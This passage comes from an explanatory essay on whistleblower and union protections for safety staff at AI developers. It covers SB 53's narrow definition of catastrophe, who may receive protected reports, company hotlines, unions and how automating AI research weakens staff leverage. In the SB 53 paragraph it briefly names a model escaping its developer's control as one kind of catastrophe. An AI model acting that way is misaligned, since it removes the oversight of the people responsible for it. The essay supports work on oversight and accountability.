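California's law, SB 53, is the strongest of these for a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously, update them every month on any investigation, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and that evidence would reveal facts that a press statement leaves out.

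But the law defines catastrophe narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even if the chatbot in the invented launch meeting harmed more than 50 people over a year, one at a time, the two testers' warning wouldn't qualify.

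Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. California's law lists managers, colleagues with the authority to fix the problem, the state's attorney general and federal authorities. It doesn't list METR, reporters or the public on X. The European directive can protect people who go public, but mostly after the authorities have failed to act or when the public is in imminent danger. Both laws are much narrower than the right to warn that the 13 employees asked for in 2024.

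British law may be somewhat more helpful to staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. It protects workers who reasonably believe that they are reporting a danger to somebody's health or safety and that doing so is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer who merely thinks a military contract is wrong would still struggle to use it.

Companies can protect staff who raise concerns beyond what the law requires. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. Contracts can also take protection away. VentureBeat reported that Kokotajlo gave up shares he had already earned so that he could criticise OpenAI, because the company's exit terms at the time forbade such criticism. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024 after the press found out about them.

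These channels protect staff only when they raise certain kinds of concern, and none gives the person who objects any power over the decision. *Who Can Say No?* describes a wider protection at Toyota, where nobody may punish a worker for pulling the cord. A developer with this rule would protect its testers even when they were wrong, as a tester with forty ambiguous transcripts needs. The paper adds that the challenge should come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch.

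### Unions

A union could give staff a permanent voice that doesn't rely on individual courage, but few AI researchers belong to one. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees founded in January 2021, cannot bargain with the company on behalf of its whole workforce. In 2025, around 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were reportedly seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its ban on weapons work.

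Labour law gives little help to staff who object to their company's military contracts. A British union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can make an employer negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over those contracts. American law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, but it usually doesn't protect protests about what the company sells or to whom. Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus in April 2024.

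Unions have sometimes won a say over technology by showing that it affects their members' jobs. Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and got limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts. AI researchers could likewise ask for enough time to test, or for protection when they refuse a task, since both are conditions of their work. That would give them some influence over a release without management having to agree that the decision is theirs, though a union would also have to represent the engineers who want to launch soon.

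### If AI can do the research

Bahat's argument that scarcity makes researchers powerful depends on their staying scarce. The companies are trying to automate AI research, and if they succeed, a walkout would harm them much less. Claude's fast-growing share of Anthropic's research and the low price of a model's attempts in *TasteVal* suggest that automation could happen quickly.

Partial automation can increase staff leverage, though. Suppose a project has ten steps and AI agents can do nine of them. The agents' work is useful only if someone does the tenth, so losing a person who can do it harms the company more than before. When agents can do that step as well, the leverage disappears almost at once. Researchers could therefore feel increasingly valuable until shortly before the company no longer needs them.

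At the end of 2026, the steps that still need people seem to include choosing what to work on and judging whether a result is meaningful. OpenAI's staff grew nearly sixfold between November 2023 and July 2026, even as AI took over most of the coding. But that growth includes sales staff and lawyers, so it doesn't show whether the company depends on more or fewer researchers than before.

A small group of indispensable researchers could act together more easily than thousands of employees could. The company could also more easily keep these researchers happy, by paying them extremely well or by choosing people who agree with it. Whistleblowing laws protect human witnesses, and a laboratory run mostly by AI agents would have fewer people who see the models up close.

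Staff who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early, and to ask for things that will outlast it. A promise to listen probably wouldn't last, because by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's reasoning, a company has less to lose by breaking a promise once it can do without the people it made the promise to. A board seat or a right written into law would be harder to withdraw.
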